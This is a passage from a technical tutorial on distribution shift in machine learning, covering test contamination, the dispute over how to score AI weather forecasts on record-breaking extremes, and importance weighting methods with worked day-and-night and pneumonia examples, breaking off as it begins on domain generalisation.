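These were small models with low accuracy, and the experiment covers only one pair of domains. The proportional loss was steady between 4 million and 57 million training images, so larger models of this type would probably show the same loss. But nobody has repeated the experiment at the scale of the largest current models, and doing so would be expensive.

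Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, tried an approach that takes less compute than retraining. They further trained an existing CLIP model to make it forget DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles. Compared with a CLIP that had the same extra training without the forgetting, its accuracy fell by an average of 9 points on those styles. It also fell by 4 points on 33 other datasets, so some of the 9 points are probably general damage, which makes this weaker evidence than retraining.

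Test designers can instead invent distortions that the web is unlikely to contain. LAION-C, from 2025, has six new distortions, one of which rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures. A very strange distortion may make a picture unrecognisable to anyone, so the designers also measured how well people recognised the distorted pictures in a laboratory. The test was hard for general-purpose models of the time such as GPT-4o, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers.

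That result is a reason not to conclude from the CLIP result that current vision models are fragile, even though contamination inflated some old scores. LAION-C has been public for over a year, so anyone using it on a new model should check whether its images have entered the training data.

A company whose customers upload drawings should want drawings in the training set, so contamination isn't a defect in the model. But a good score on drawings isn't evidence of how the model will handle infrared images, or anything else it hasn't seen.

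### Record-breaking weather and the choice of metric

Even with a fair comparison and a new test, the metric can make a model appear to fail out-of-distribution, as a 2026 dispute over weather forecasts shows.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a leading physics model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather made from observations and a physics model. All four models are deterministic, meaning they give one number for each place and time rather than a range of possibilities.

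The researchers found the most extreme heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017 for each land grid cell in each calendar month. They then collected the cases in 2020 that went beyond those limits, which numbered 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. One heatwave can produce cases in many neighbouring cells.

The AI models mostly beat HRES across all weather, but on record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models forecast too few records, and the ones they did forecast were too mild. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest values in training. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models had a structural problem with extrapolation.

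In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Tandon (2026) reports that Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly. Another team member said in a press release from KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, that physics models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. An outside researcher told Tandon that the AI models were an older generation and that newer ones forecast probabilities.

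### Why an ideal forecast looks bad on records

Suppose the record temperature is 40 °C and, given everything anyone can know today, tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 35, 37, 39, 41 or 43 °C. A model that minimises squared error should forecast the average, 39 °C, and over many such days its errors average zero.

If we count only the days that broke the record, the temperature was 41 or 43 °C, with an average of 42, so the forecast was 3 degrees too low on average. On the days that beat the record by more than 2 degrees, the forecast was 4 degrees too low. The forecast looks worse when we select days that beat the record by more, although nobody could have made a better one from the same information.

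Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, give the general argument. Let μ be the ideal average forecast, Z the outcome and u the threshold. The average error on the selected days is

μ − E[Z | Z > u]

which is negative whenever some outcomes fall on each side of u. Raising u discards the mildest of the remaining outcomes, so the error can only stay the same or become more negative. Growing underprediction is therefore what one should expect from a good average forecast, whether or not the model can extrapolate.

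Scoring forecasts only on record days also rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, a forecaster who said 42 °C every day would have a mean squared error of 1 on record days, compared with 10 for the ideal forecast. Over all days, the same forecaster's error would be 17, compared with 8 for the ideal forecast.

HRES simulates one possible future instead of averaging over many, so it reaches extreme values more often. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared it with the average of the European centre's other physics forecast, an ensemble of 50 simulations with slightly different starting points. HRES had a much lower error on heat records. If a low error on records showed an ability to extrapolate, the ensemble average would seem to lack that ability, even though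 it also comes from physics simulations.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the dilemma by also counting false alarms and by comparing GraphCast with HRES on cases where both had forecast a record. HRES did better in those comparisons too, so the dilemma alone is not enough to reject their result.

Two later studies changed the metric but still tested only deterministic models. In June 2026, Biegert, Allen and colleagues converted each model's single-number forecasts into probabilities using the same method, which corrects for forecasts that are consistently too mild or too extreme (*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*). After this conversion, GraphCast and FuXi were more informative about extremes than HRES in most settings. The conversion was fitted to the same data used for testing, so the result shows the forecasts' potential rather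 than what a user would get today.

Zhang then joined a comparison of several metrics on the records of 2022. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, reproduced the win for HRES when they scored only the observed records. With a squared error that also counts false alarms, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. Their error rates imply the following numbers for every 100 heat records that occurred, over forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

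| Model | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82 | 18 |

A city that used these forecasts directly as yes-or-no warnings would do better with HRES than with Aurora if a missed record did more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, and better with Aurora otherwise. This choice doesn't depend on whether Aurora can extrapolate in some deeper sense.

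The metric that favours the AI models is also biased. It penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and it still favours models that forecast an average. Biegert and colleagues concluded that the four models contained similar information about extremes, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and differed mainly in how often they forecast extremes.

### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

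A fairer test gives AI and physics models the same task. A probabilistic AI model, like a physics ensemble, produces many possible futures, and the fraction that break a record is its forecast probability of a record. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 otherwise. A 30% forecast therefore scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

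Wessel and colleagues compared two such models, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the physics ensemble on heat in 2022. For forecasts made three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% lower than the physics ensemble's. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every simulation in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

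Weather services usually correct the raw ensemble with statistics before issuing a forecast, which narrows the AI models' lead. The corrected ensemble missed only 9% to 16% of records entirely, about as few as the AI models did. But its Brier score improved by only 14%, so the AI models still did better on that fairer measure.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year. They scored the forecasts on both whether a record was broken and by how much. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble, by 18% to 34% on heat records and by 34% to 41% on cold ones. For heat, the lead grew to between 55% and 62% when they raised the threshold to two standard deviations beyond the record, whereas a ceiling on AI forecasts would be expected to shrink it.

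That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Only 28 cases in the year were so far beyond the record, and the physics ensemble forecast such extremes about eight times too often, so much of the AI models' lead came from fewer false alarms. Even at the ordinary record threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases where no record occurred. Avoiding false alarms has some value for a warning service, but it doesn't show that a model can forecast the records that do occur.

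The advantage also shrank with lead time, to between 2% and 10% on heat records at ten days. The AI models did less well on wind. Three of the four beat the physics ensemble on ordinary wind records, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse at two days. For winds two standard deviations beyond the record, two of the other three were also slightly worse than the physics ensemble at ten days.

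### How the reference data reverse the ranking

All these scores compare a forecast with what happened, but there isn't a thermometer in every grid cell, so researchers use reconstructions instead. One is ERA5, which most of the AI models were trained on. Another is HRES-fc0, the starting state of the HRES forecasts, which has finer detail. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

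Van Velthoven and colleagues went back to the deterministic models and changed only the reference. The table gives typical errors (root mean square) two days ahead, for the same forecasts and the same set of records, which they had picked out with ERA5:

| Records | Model | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| Heat (°C) | GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
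| Cold (°C) | HRES | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| Cold (°C) | GraphCast | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| Wind (m/s) | GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold, each model wins when scored against the reference closest to its own data. For heat, the winner also changes with the reference on cases where both models had forecast a record, so the reversal isn't just another effect of selecting extreme outcomes. This weakens Zhang and colleagues' defence. Their main comparison scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0. HRES won when they scored all the models against HRES-fc0, but Van Velthoven and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice of reference could account for much of that win.

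The choice of reference dataset also affects scores for the newer AI ensembles. When Van Velthoven and colleagues used HRES-fc0 as the reference, three of their four models, all trained on ERA5, generally did worse than the physics ensemble on ordinary heat records. The exception was WeatherNext 2, whose developers had tuned it on HRES-fc0. Wessel and colleagues' two AI models had also been tuned to HRES-fc0, and they lost much of their lead when ERA5 was the reference.

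Forecasts can instead be scored against weather station measurements, though this is an imperfect solution because both reconstructions use station data. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% lower than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that the AI advantage on heat is real, but it covers one year, and there is no equivalent check for wind.

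Zhang and colleagues were right that the older AI models underestimate how often records occur and how extreme they are, which matters to anyone who reads those models' output as a literal forecast. The errors they measured don't establish the stronger claim that AI models can't forecast beyond their training data, and the newer models' heat forecasts are evidence against it. Physics World reports that the team is now running the same kind of test on probabilistic models.

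It is also unclear how far outside the training distribution a local record is. A temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary a few hundred kilometres away, and a global model's training data would include it there. Wessel and colleagues point to a more direct experiment, in which researchers remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the model, much as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with drawings.

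## Reweighting the training data to match deployment

In the day and night example, only 10% of the company's labelled images are night images, compared with half of its customer's images. Its developers can make each night image count for more, both when they train the model and when they measure its error. This method, called importance weighting, requires a sample of the customer's images but no labels for them.

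### The identity and its two conditions

Write R(x) for the model's expected loss on input x. The expected loss under Q is the sum of Q(x)R(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by P(x) gives

E_Q[ℓ] = Σ Q(x) R(x) = Σ P(x) · (Q(x)/P(x)) · R(x) = E_P[w(x) ℓ]

where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is the importance weight. Expected loss under Q therefore equals expected weighted loss under P, and the developers can estimate the latter from the labelled examples they already have.

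In the example, a day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 and a night image gets 0.5/0.1 = 5. The model errs on 5% of day images and 30% of night images, so its weighted error on the held-out training data is

0.9 × 0.556 × 5% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 17.5%

This is the error the customer will see, whereas the unweighted figure was 7.5%.

The derivation uses the same R(x) for both distributions, so the correct answers must not change between training and deployment. This condition holds under covariate shift but not under concept shift. Dividing by P(x) also requires P to cover Q: every input Q can produce must have positive probability under P. If 20% of the customer's images are infrared and the training data have none, the weighted average omits the infrared images, and the exact weights average 0.8 over the training data instead of 1.

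### When weighting changes the trained model

Weighting a held-out test is useful for any model, but weighting the training loss may not be. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed this for maximum likelihood, which picks the model that makes the observed answers most probable. With a large sample, Q(x)/P(x) is the best weight if none of the available models is correct, but equal weights are best if one of them is.

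Suppose the true answer is x² and the developers fit a straight line. The training inputs are mostly 0 and 1, with a few 2s, so the fitted line is close to y = x. It predicts about 2 at x = 2, where the true answer is 4. If the deployment inputs are mostly 1 and 2, reweighting the training data moves the line towards y = 3x − 2, which is right at both points. The line is now wrong at 0, but few deployment inputs are near 0. A quadratic model would fit all three points with or without the weights.

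A correct model has the lowest expected log loss at every x, so it also has the lowest average loss, whatever weight each x receives (Tian, 2024, *Lecture 3*). Weights then only add noise, because they make the result depend on fewer examples. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira chose an intermediate degree of weighting by estimating the loss that each choice would produce.

Flexible models can be wrong too, for example when they can represent only smooth functions and the truth has a sudden jump. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) studied kernel ridge regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. As the data grow, the fitted model approaches the best available approximation to the truth, as measured on the weighted distribution it was fitted to. Getting the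 best approximation for Q can therefore require weights. A larger class of models can approximate the truth more closely, which leaves less for the weights to improve.

### Estimating the weights

For photographs or patient records, nobody knows P(x) or Q(x). Estimating each separately and dividing works badly when the inputs have many variables. Developers can instead train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart:

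1. They pool n_P training inputs with n_Q deployment inputs and ignore the original labels.
2. They train a classifier to predict which set each input came from. Let c(x) be its probability that x came from deployment.
3. They convert the odds into a weight: w(x) = (n_P/n_Q) · c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

The formula works because, among pooled inputs of a given kind x, the ratio of deployment inputs to training inputs is n_Q Q(x) / (n_P P(x)). This ratio is the odds that such an input came from deployment, and multiplying it by n_P/n_Q leaves Q(x)/P(x).

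Say the company has 1,000 training images and 200 images from the customer, half of them taken at night. The combined pool contains 1,000 day images, of which 100 are the customer's, so the odds that a day image is the customer's are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1,000/200 gives a weight of 0.556. The pool also contains 200 night images, of which 100 are the customer's, so the odds are 1 to 1 and the weight is 5.

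This method needs accurate probabilities, and small errors matter most when the probability is close to 1. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.995, for example, roughly doubles the odds, from 99 to 199. The developers should also compute each example's weight with a classifier that was not trained on that example, since an overfitted classifier will give overly extreme probabilities for its own training inputs.

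Kernel mean matching chooses the weights without a classifier. It makes the weighted training inputs match the deployment inputs in their averages over a very large set of features, which a similarity function defines. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) introduced KLIEP, which models w(x) as a sum of smooth bumps centred on deployment inputs. KLIEP sets the heights of the bumps to maximize the average log weight on deployment inputs, while keeping the average weight on training inputs at 1. Developers can choose the bump width by checking the fit on held-out deployment inputs.

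Sugiyama and colleagues compared these methods on nine small datasets, with 100 training examples each. Relative to training without weights, KLIEP reduced the average test error by 6%. The classifier method increased it by 6%, and separate density estimates by 7%. With kernel mean matching, the change ranged from a 2% reduction to a 20% increase, depending on one setting. These are old results on small models, but they show that badly estimated weights can be worse than none.

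### Weights for label shift

Under label shift, the weight depends only on the class: w(y) = Q(y)/P(y). The developers don't have the deployment labels, but they can estimate Q(y) from how often a classifier predicts each class on the deployment inputs. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, the source of the pneumonia example, does this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class for examples of each true class.

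In that example, 90% of patients with pneumonia cough, as do 10% of the rest. A crude classifier could predict pneumonia for anyone who coughs. Suppose that during the outbreak it flags 18% of patients. If q is the fraction who have pneumonia, then

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.18

so q = 10%. Before the outbreak it was 1%, so patients with pneumonia get a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and the others get 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. With more classes, let C_ij be the fraction of held-out training examples for which the classifier predicts class i and the truth is class j, and let μ_i be the fraction of deployment inputs for which it predicts i. The weights solve the linear equations

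μ_i = Σ_j C_ij w_j

The classifier can be quite inaccurate, as long as it responds differently to each class. With 1,000 outbreak patients, sampling error in the 18% figure causes an error of about 1.5 percentage points in q. But if only 12% of patients with pneumonia coughed, compared with 10% of the rest, the error in q would be nearly 50 points, making the estimate useless.

When the answer is a continuous quantity, such as a price, the weights form a curve and the equations become an integral equation. Liu and Guo (2026), in *Learning under Target Shift*, proved how quickly one estimate of that curve improves with more data. If there is enough data to estimate the weights, the final model learns as fast as ordinary kernel regression without a shift, but otherwise errors in the weights become the main source of the model's error.

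### How much data is left

Weighted examples give a less precise estimate than the same number of examples drawn from Q. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 900 day and 100 night images, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 900 × 0.309 + 100 × 25 = 2,778. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/2,778 = 360, or 36% of the data.

The formula uses the weights but not the losses. Here the heavily weighted night images also have more variable losses, so the 17.5% estimate is about as precise as one from 250 of the customer's own images. Its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for an estimate from 1,000 labelled customer images.

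As Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show, the fraction n_eff/n approaches 1/E_P[w²] in large samples, and using more input variables can never increase this limit. The decline can be very fast. Suppose each input variable has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the others, and its mean moves from 0 in training to 0.5 in deployment. For one variable, the weight is exp(0.5x − 0.125) and its mean square under P is exp(0.25). With d variables, the mean squares multiply, so the fraction left is exp(−0.25d):

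| Input variables | Share of the data left | Effective sample size from 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 7,788 |
| 5 | 29% | 2,865 |
| 10 | 8.2% | 821 |
| 20 | 0.7% | 67 |

A shift of half a standard deviation in one variable is fairly mild. When twenty variables each shift by that much, the median training example has a weight of 0.08, and a few examples with very large weights bring the average up to 1.

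Maia Polo and Vicente recommend reducing the number of variables before weighting. This helps if the discarded variables don't affect the answer, but a careless choice can remove the shift that the developers wanted to correct. If the company estimated its weights without any information about whether an image was taken by day or night, the effective sample size would return to 100% and the estimated error to 7.5%.

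### Clipping, normalising and weighted validation

Developers often clip the weights, replacing any weight above a chosen limit with that limit. Clipping the night weight at 3 raises the effective sample size from 36% to 54% of the data. But night images then count as 37.5% of the total instead of half, so the estimated error falls to 14.4%, about 3 points too low. Clipping can still be worthwhile when a few examples would otherwise determine the result. Gogolashvili and colleagues proved that, with a well-chosen limit, clipped weights can make kernel ridge regression converge faster than exact weights do.

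Normalising means dividing by the sum of the weights when averaging, instead of by the number of examples. The estimated error rate then can't exceed 100%, and errors in the overall scale of the weights cancel out. However, normalising also hides the missing 20% in the infrared example, because normalised weights always average 1. It is therefore better to check the average weight before normalising.

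Developers should also use the same weights in validation. The two day and night classifiers from section 1 have the same held-out error, so ordinary validation can't distinguish them. Weighted validation gives error rates of 17.5% for one and 11.5% for the other, so the developers would choose the right one. This is useful even if they trained both models without weights. But weighted validation can't choose between two ways of estimating the weights, because the score depends on the weights. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore wanted a separate check for KLIEP.

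### Why the effect fades in networks that fit all their data

Large neural networks can fit every training example. Once a network makes no errors on the training data, there is no tradeoff between errors on day images and errors on night images, so it isn't obvious what reweighting the examples would change.

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small network to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network called dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relation to the class weights.

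The final networks trained with 17 different weightings agreed on 82% of test images on average, after a majority vote among nine copies for each weighting. Copies with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed on 78%. The vote slightly inflates the first figure, but changing the weighting evidently mattered no more than changing the seed.

Byrd and Lipton also gave 5% of the training images in each class the wrong label, and the weights still had little effect on the trained network. This tested whether the weights had no effect before because each photograph has one clear answer, which no weighting should change. When some labels are wrong, the ideal classifier does depend on the weights.

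These networks are old and small, and the effect took a long time to disappear. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to recognise when two sentences have the same meaning, the predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle when the weights were more extreme. Developers usually fine-tuned BERT for three or four passes, so an ordinary fine-tuning run may end while the weights still affect the predictions.

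The reason for the fading lies in the loss function. Let m be an example's margin, the size of the score in favour of the correct class, which is negative if the model gets the example wrong. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is close to e^(−m) once m is large. Multiplying it by a weight gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as subtracting ln 5 = 1.6 from the margin, and a weight of 256 subtracts 5.5. After the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the network's scores, which also scales up the margins. When the margins reach the hundreds, subtracting 1.6 from some of them has little effect. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the loss, and training moves the boundary as far from them as possible. Giving an example a weight of 5 or copying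 it five times doesn't move this boundary.

In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) proved that if a line can separate the classes, importance weights affect how quickly a linear model approaches its final boundary but not where that boundary is. Convergence is very slow, with an error bound that shrinks as one over the logarithm of the number of training steps. If no line can separate the classes, the weights do affect the final boundary.

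Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, replied that the loss function was to blame and not the size of the network. They used a loss with a polynomial tail, which in its simplest form is 1/m for margins above 1. Now

w · (1/m) = 1/(m/w)

A weight of 5 divides the margin by 5 instead of subtracting 1.6 from it, so its proportional effect is the same at a margin of 500 as at a margin of 10.

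They tested the new loss on cats and dogs, with ten times as many cats in training, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with sex. The networks trained until they fitted all the data. With weights, the new loss improved test accuracy by up to 9% over cross-entropy. It worked better with exaggerated weights than with the usual Q(x)/P(x), and in the first experiments they raised the usual weights to the power of 1.5 or 2. In the simplified case they analysed, a 10-to-1 imbalance requires a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10.

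Having to tune that power makes importance weighting much less appealing, because the shift itself is supposed to determine the weights. Simpler remedies also helped. Stopping training early improved the accuracy of weighted cross-entropy on both datasets, and the new loss then had no statistically significant advantage on CelebA. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, preserved some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not.

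Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of one class changed the network's predictions when weighting did not. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, discarding examples until the groups were equal in size was a strong baseline. Discarding examples is probably the easiest method for developers with plenty of data to try first.

### When the groups are known

Waterbirds, the set of bird photographs from the first section, is a standard test for remedies of this kind. Each image shows a land bird or water bird cut from one photograph and pasted onto a land or water background. In training, about 95% of the birds have a matching background, so the background is a spurious feature. Each combination of bird and background forms a group. If all four groups were equally common in deployment, each of the 56 training images in the smallest group, water birds on land, would need a weight of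 21. Discarding images until the groups were equal would leave only 224 images.

Importance weights also require a forecast of how common each group will be. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, avoids the forecast by training for the worst group:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g)

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) adapted this idea to neural networks. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses. The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can't be higher than the loss on the worst group. If the worst-group loss is also low on new data, the loss will therefore be low under every subpopulation shift among those groups.

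Obtaining the guarantee can lower accuracy on the original mixture. Suppose group DRO changed the day and night classifier's errors from 5% and 30% to 12% and 15%. Its error on an equal mix of day and night images would fall from 17.5% to 13.5%, but its error on the original data, which is 90% day images, would rise from 7.5% to 12.3%. The new classifier would be better only if more than about a third of the images were taken at night.

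Group DRO has the same problem as fixed weights when a network fits all its training data. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the one where the network often fails on new images. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needed strong regularisation, such as a large L2 penalty or early stopping. This keeps the network from fitting all the training data, so the training losses still show which group it does worst on.

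Last-layer retraining changes much less of the model. A neural network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, or features, and its last layer adds them up with different weights to produce the answer. Developers train the whole network in the ordinary way, then freeze the earlier layers and retrain the last one on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. In a balanced set of Waterbirds images, the background no longer predicts the bird, so relying on the background doesn't help the new last layer classify the images.

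Retraining only the last layer can work only if the frozen features contain information about the bird as well as the background. If they do, a few hundred balanced images may be enough, because the last layer has few parameters compared with the whole network. If the earlier layers have discarded the bird's shape, the developers have to retrain them too.

All these methods need someone to identify the groups. For the skin-cancer classifier, someone has to know that surgical ink is a problem and mark which images contain it. Group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, while last-layer retraining needs them only for the balanced set, which is much less work when people have to add the labels by hand.

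### Updating the weights during training

If weights are hard to estimate from thousands of pixels, developers can estimate them from the network's features. But these features change as the network trains, so weights computed at the start become outdated. Dynamic importance weighting re-estimates them for each small batch of training examples. It requires a small labelled sample from Q, which lets it correct for changed answers as well as changed inputs.

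One version reduces each example to a single number, the network's current loss on it, and chooses weights that make the training losses resemble the losses on the sample from Q. This largely avoids the problem of dimension, but the method can't distinguish between two very different images with the same loss.

The original form solved a full optimisation problem for every batch. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators*, replaced this with a small update, usually a single step that starts from each example's previous weight. They report accuracy as good as or better than the original's, with much less training time. The new version also works with several measures of the difference between P and Q, including the one KLIEP uses.

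Dynamic weighting needs labels from Q, so a developer should compare it with fine-tuning the model on those labels. It is more attractive when the labelled sample is too small for fine-tuning.

### Weights for language-model outputs

A related problem arises when a company replaces one language model with another. It may want to use human ratings of the old model's answers to estimate how people would rate the new model's. Here P is the distribution of the old model's answers, and Q is the distribution of the new model's answers. The weight for an answer is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one.

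A language model writes one token at a time, so this weight is a product of one ratio per token. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such ratios across the sciences. It states that if the ratios at each step are independent and have the same distribution, the mean square of the product is the mean square of one ratio raised to the power of the number of tokens. If the mean square for a single token is 1.01, the two models are almost the same at each step, but the effective sample size for an answer of 500 tokens is 1/1.01⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7% of the data, the same as for the twenty shifted variables above.

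Nearly all the weights in a sample of realistic size are then close to zero. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how a standard method of combining human and automatic ratings fails as a result. The method averages the automatic ratings of the new answers, then uses weighted human ratings of the old answers to correct the automatic rater's mistakes. When the weights are this small, the correction nearly vanishes and the automatic rater's errors remain. Companies that use a model through an online interface often can't see its token probabilities.

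OTROPE, their alternative, turns each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then chooses weights for the old answers that minimise the total distance between them and the new answers. In its basic form, this amounts to matching each new answer to the most similar old one. An old answer that is the closest match for 3% of the new answers gets 3% of the total weight. The final estimate is

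average automatic rating of the new answers + Σ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − automatic ratingᵢ)

where the sum runs over the old answers and the weights add up to 1. Two answers with different wording but the same meaning can now stand in for each other, although the new model might almost never produce the old wording.

Xiang and colleagues report that OTROPE beat existing methods on both simulated and real evaluation tasks. With its correction, groups of weaker language models rated answers almost as well as stronger models, and sometimes better. But OTROPE always finds a nearest old answer, even when none is close. If the new model makes a kind of mistake that the old one never made, the human ratings contain no information about it. A company using this method should check the distances as well as the final score, and get human ratings for the new answers furthest from any old one.

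### Variables that the weights leave out

Weights based on a model's numerical representation of a text can't correct for a shift in anything the representation leaves out. The representation loses some of what a human reader would notice, and the text itself doesn't record everything that affects its correct label. For example, two groups of readers may judge the same comment differently, and the deployment data may have a larger share of readers from one group than the training data does.

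Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give a limit on the resulting error in the estimated loss:

|error| ≤ ρ · C_Y · C_D · σ · ν

The developers can estimate σ and ν from the data. σ is the typical error in predicting the model's loss from the observed variables, and ν² is the mean squared weight. The other three quantities describe the hidden variables. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in loss that the hidden variables explain, C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase the mean squared weight, and ρ, which is at most 1, reflects how closely these two effects are related.

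In the day and night example, σ is 0.25 and ν is 1.67. If C_Y² and C_D² are both 0.1 and ρ takes its worst-case value, the limit is 0.1 × 0.25 × 1.67, or about 4 percentage points. The customer's error could then be as high as 21.7% instead of 17.5%.

Since ν² is one divided by the fraction of the data left after weighting, a small effective sample size also makes the estimate more sensitive to hidden variables. For the twenty shifted variables, ν is about 12, seven times as large as in the day and night example. Collecting more training data reduces the weighted estimate's noise but not this sensitivity.

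Nobody can measure C_Y and C_D directly. Lin and colleagues suggest judging which values are plausible by comparing hidden variables with those in the data, for instance by asking whether a hidden variable could matter as much as the most important known one. They also trained models to minimise the worst-case loss, and report that these performed better on the deployment distribution than models trained with the usual correction. If developers have some labels from Q, they can work out from the observed loss how strong the hidden variables would have to be.

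### Signs that weighting is failing

The effective sample size is the quickest check. No single threshold suits every problem, but an effective sample of 67 is too small to support a claim about a difference of two percentage points. Developers can also remove the ten examples with the largest weights and recalculate the estimated error. If it changes a lot, those ten examples largely determined the original estimate.

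If the classifier separates training inputs from deployment inputs almost perfectly, the two distributions hardly overlap and reweighting will work poorly. The cause may be a trivial difference, such as file format, that the developers can remove. If the cause is a new kind of camera, they need images from that camera.

Developers can check the estimated weights without any deployment labels. The weights should average about 1 over the training data, and weighted averages of known variables should match the averages in deployment. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (Enabe and Provasi, 2026) builds both tests into its method. In the day and night example, night images should make up half of the total weight. If they make up 30%, the estimated weights are wrong.

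Developers who train a model with weights should also train one without them and compare the two models' predictions on deployment inputs. If the predictions differ no more than those of two models trained identically except for the random seed, the weights had little effect. The developers can then try stopping training earlier or equalising the groups by discarding examples. The weights may also have been unnecessary because the model already fits both groups well, which the weighted error on held-out data would show.

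Weights can pass all these tests and still give the wrong answer if the correct labels have changed. Enabe and Provasi used weights to calculate upper limits on a model's deployment error, assuming covariate shift. On real data, one set of limits held less often than it should have, and the failures correlated with how much class frequencies had changed, although their method assumed no such change.

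A small labelled sample from deployment is the best protection against this. By labelling 200 of the customer's images, the company could measure the error to within about 5 percentage points. If it found an error of 30% where the weighted estimate was 17.5%, sampling noise would not explain the difference. It should then stop adjusting the weights and find out what else has changed.

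## Training on several domains to handle an unseen one

Importance weighting requires a sample of inputs from deployment. A company that wants to sell a tumour detector to hospitals it has never worked with has no such sample, but it may have labelled images from several other hospitals. Domain generalisation means training on several domains, here hospitals, so that the model works on one it has not seen. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) contrasts it with unsupervised domain adaptation, in which developers also have unlabelled inputs from the new domain during training.

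Many papers on the subject use PACS, a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of things, such as dogs, guitars and houses, in four styles: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on three styles, test on the fourth, and average the results over the four choices of test style.

Since the developers have no data from the new domain, they have to assume that some property their training domains share will also hold there. The methods differ in which shared property they rely on.

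### A limit on the error in a new domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved a limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. For a classifier h that chooses between two classes, it is

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + D + J

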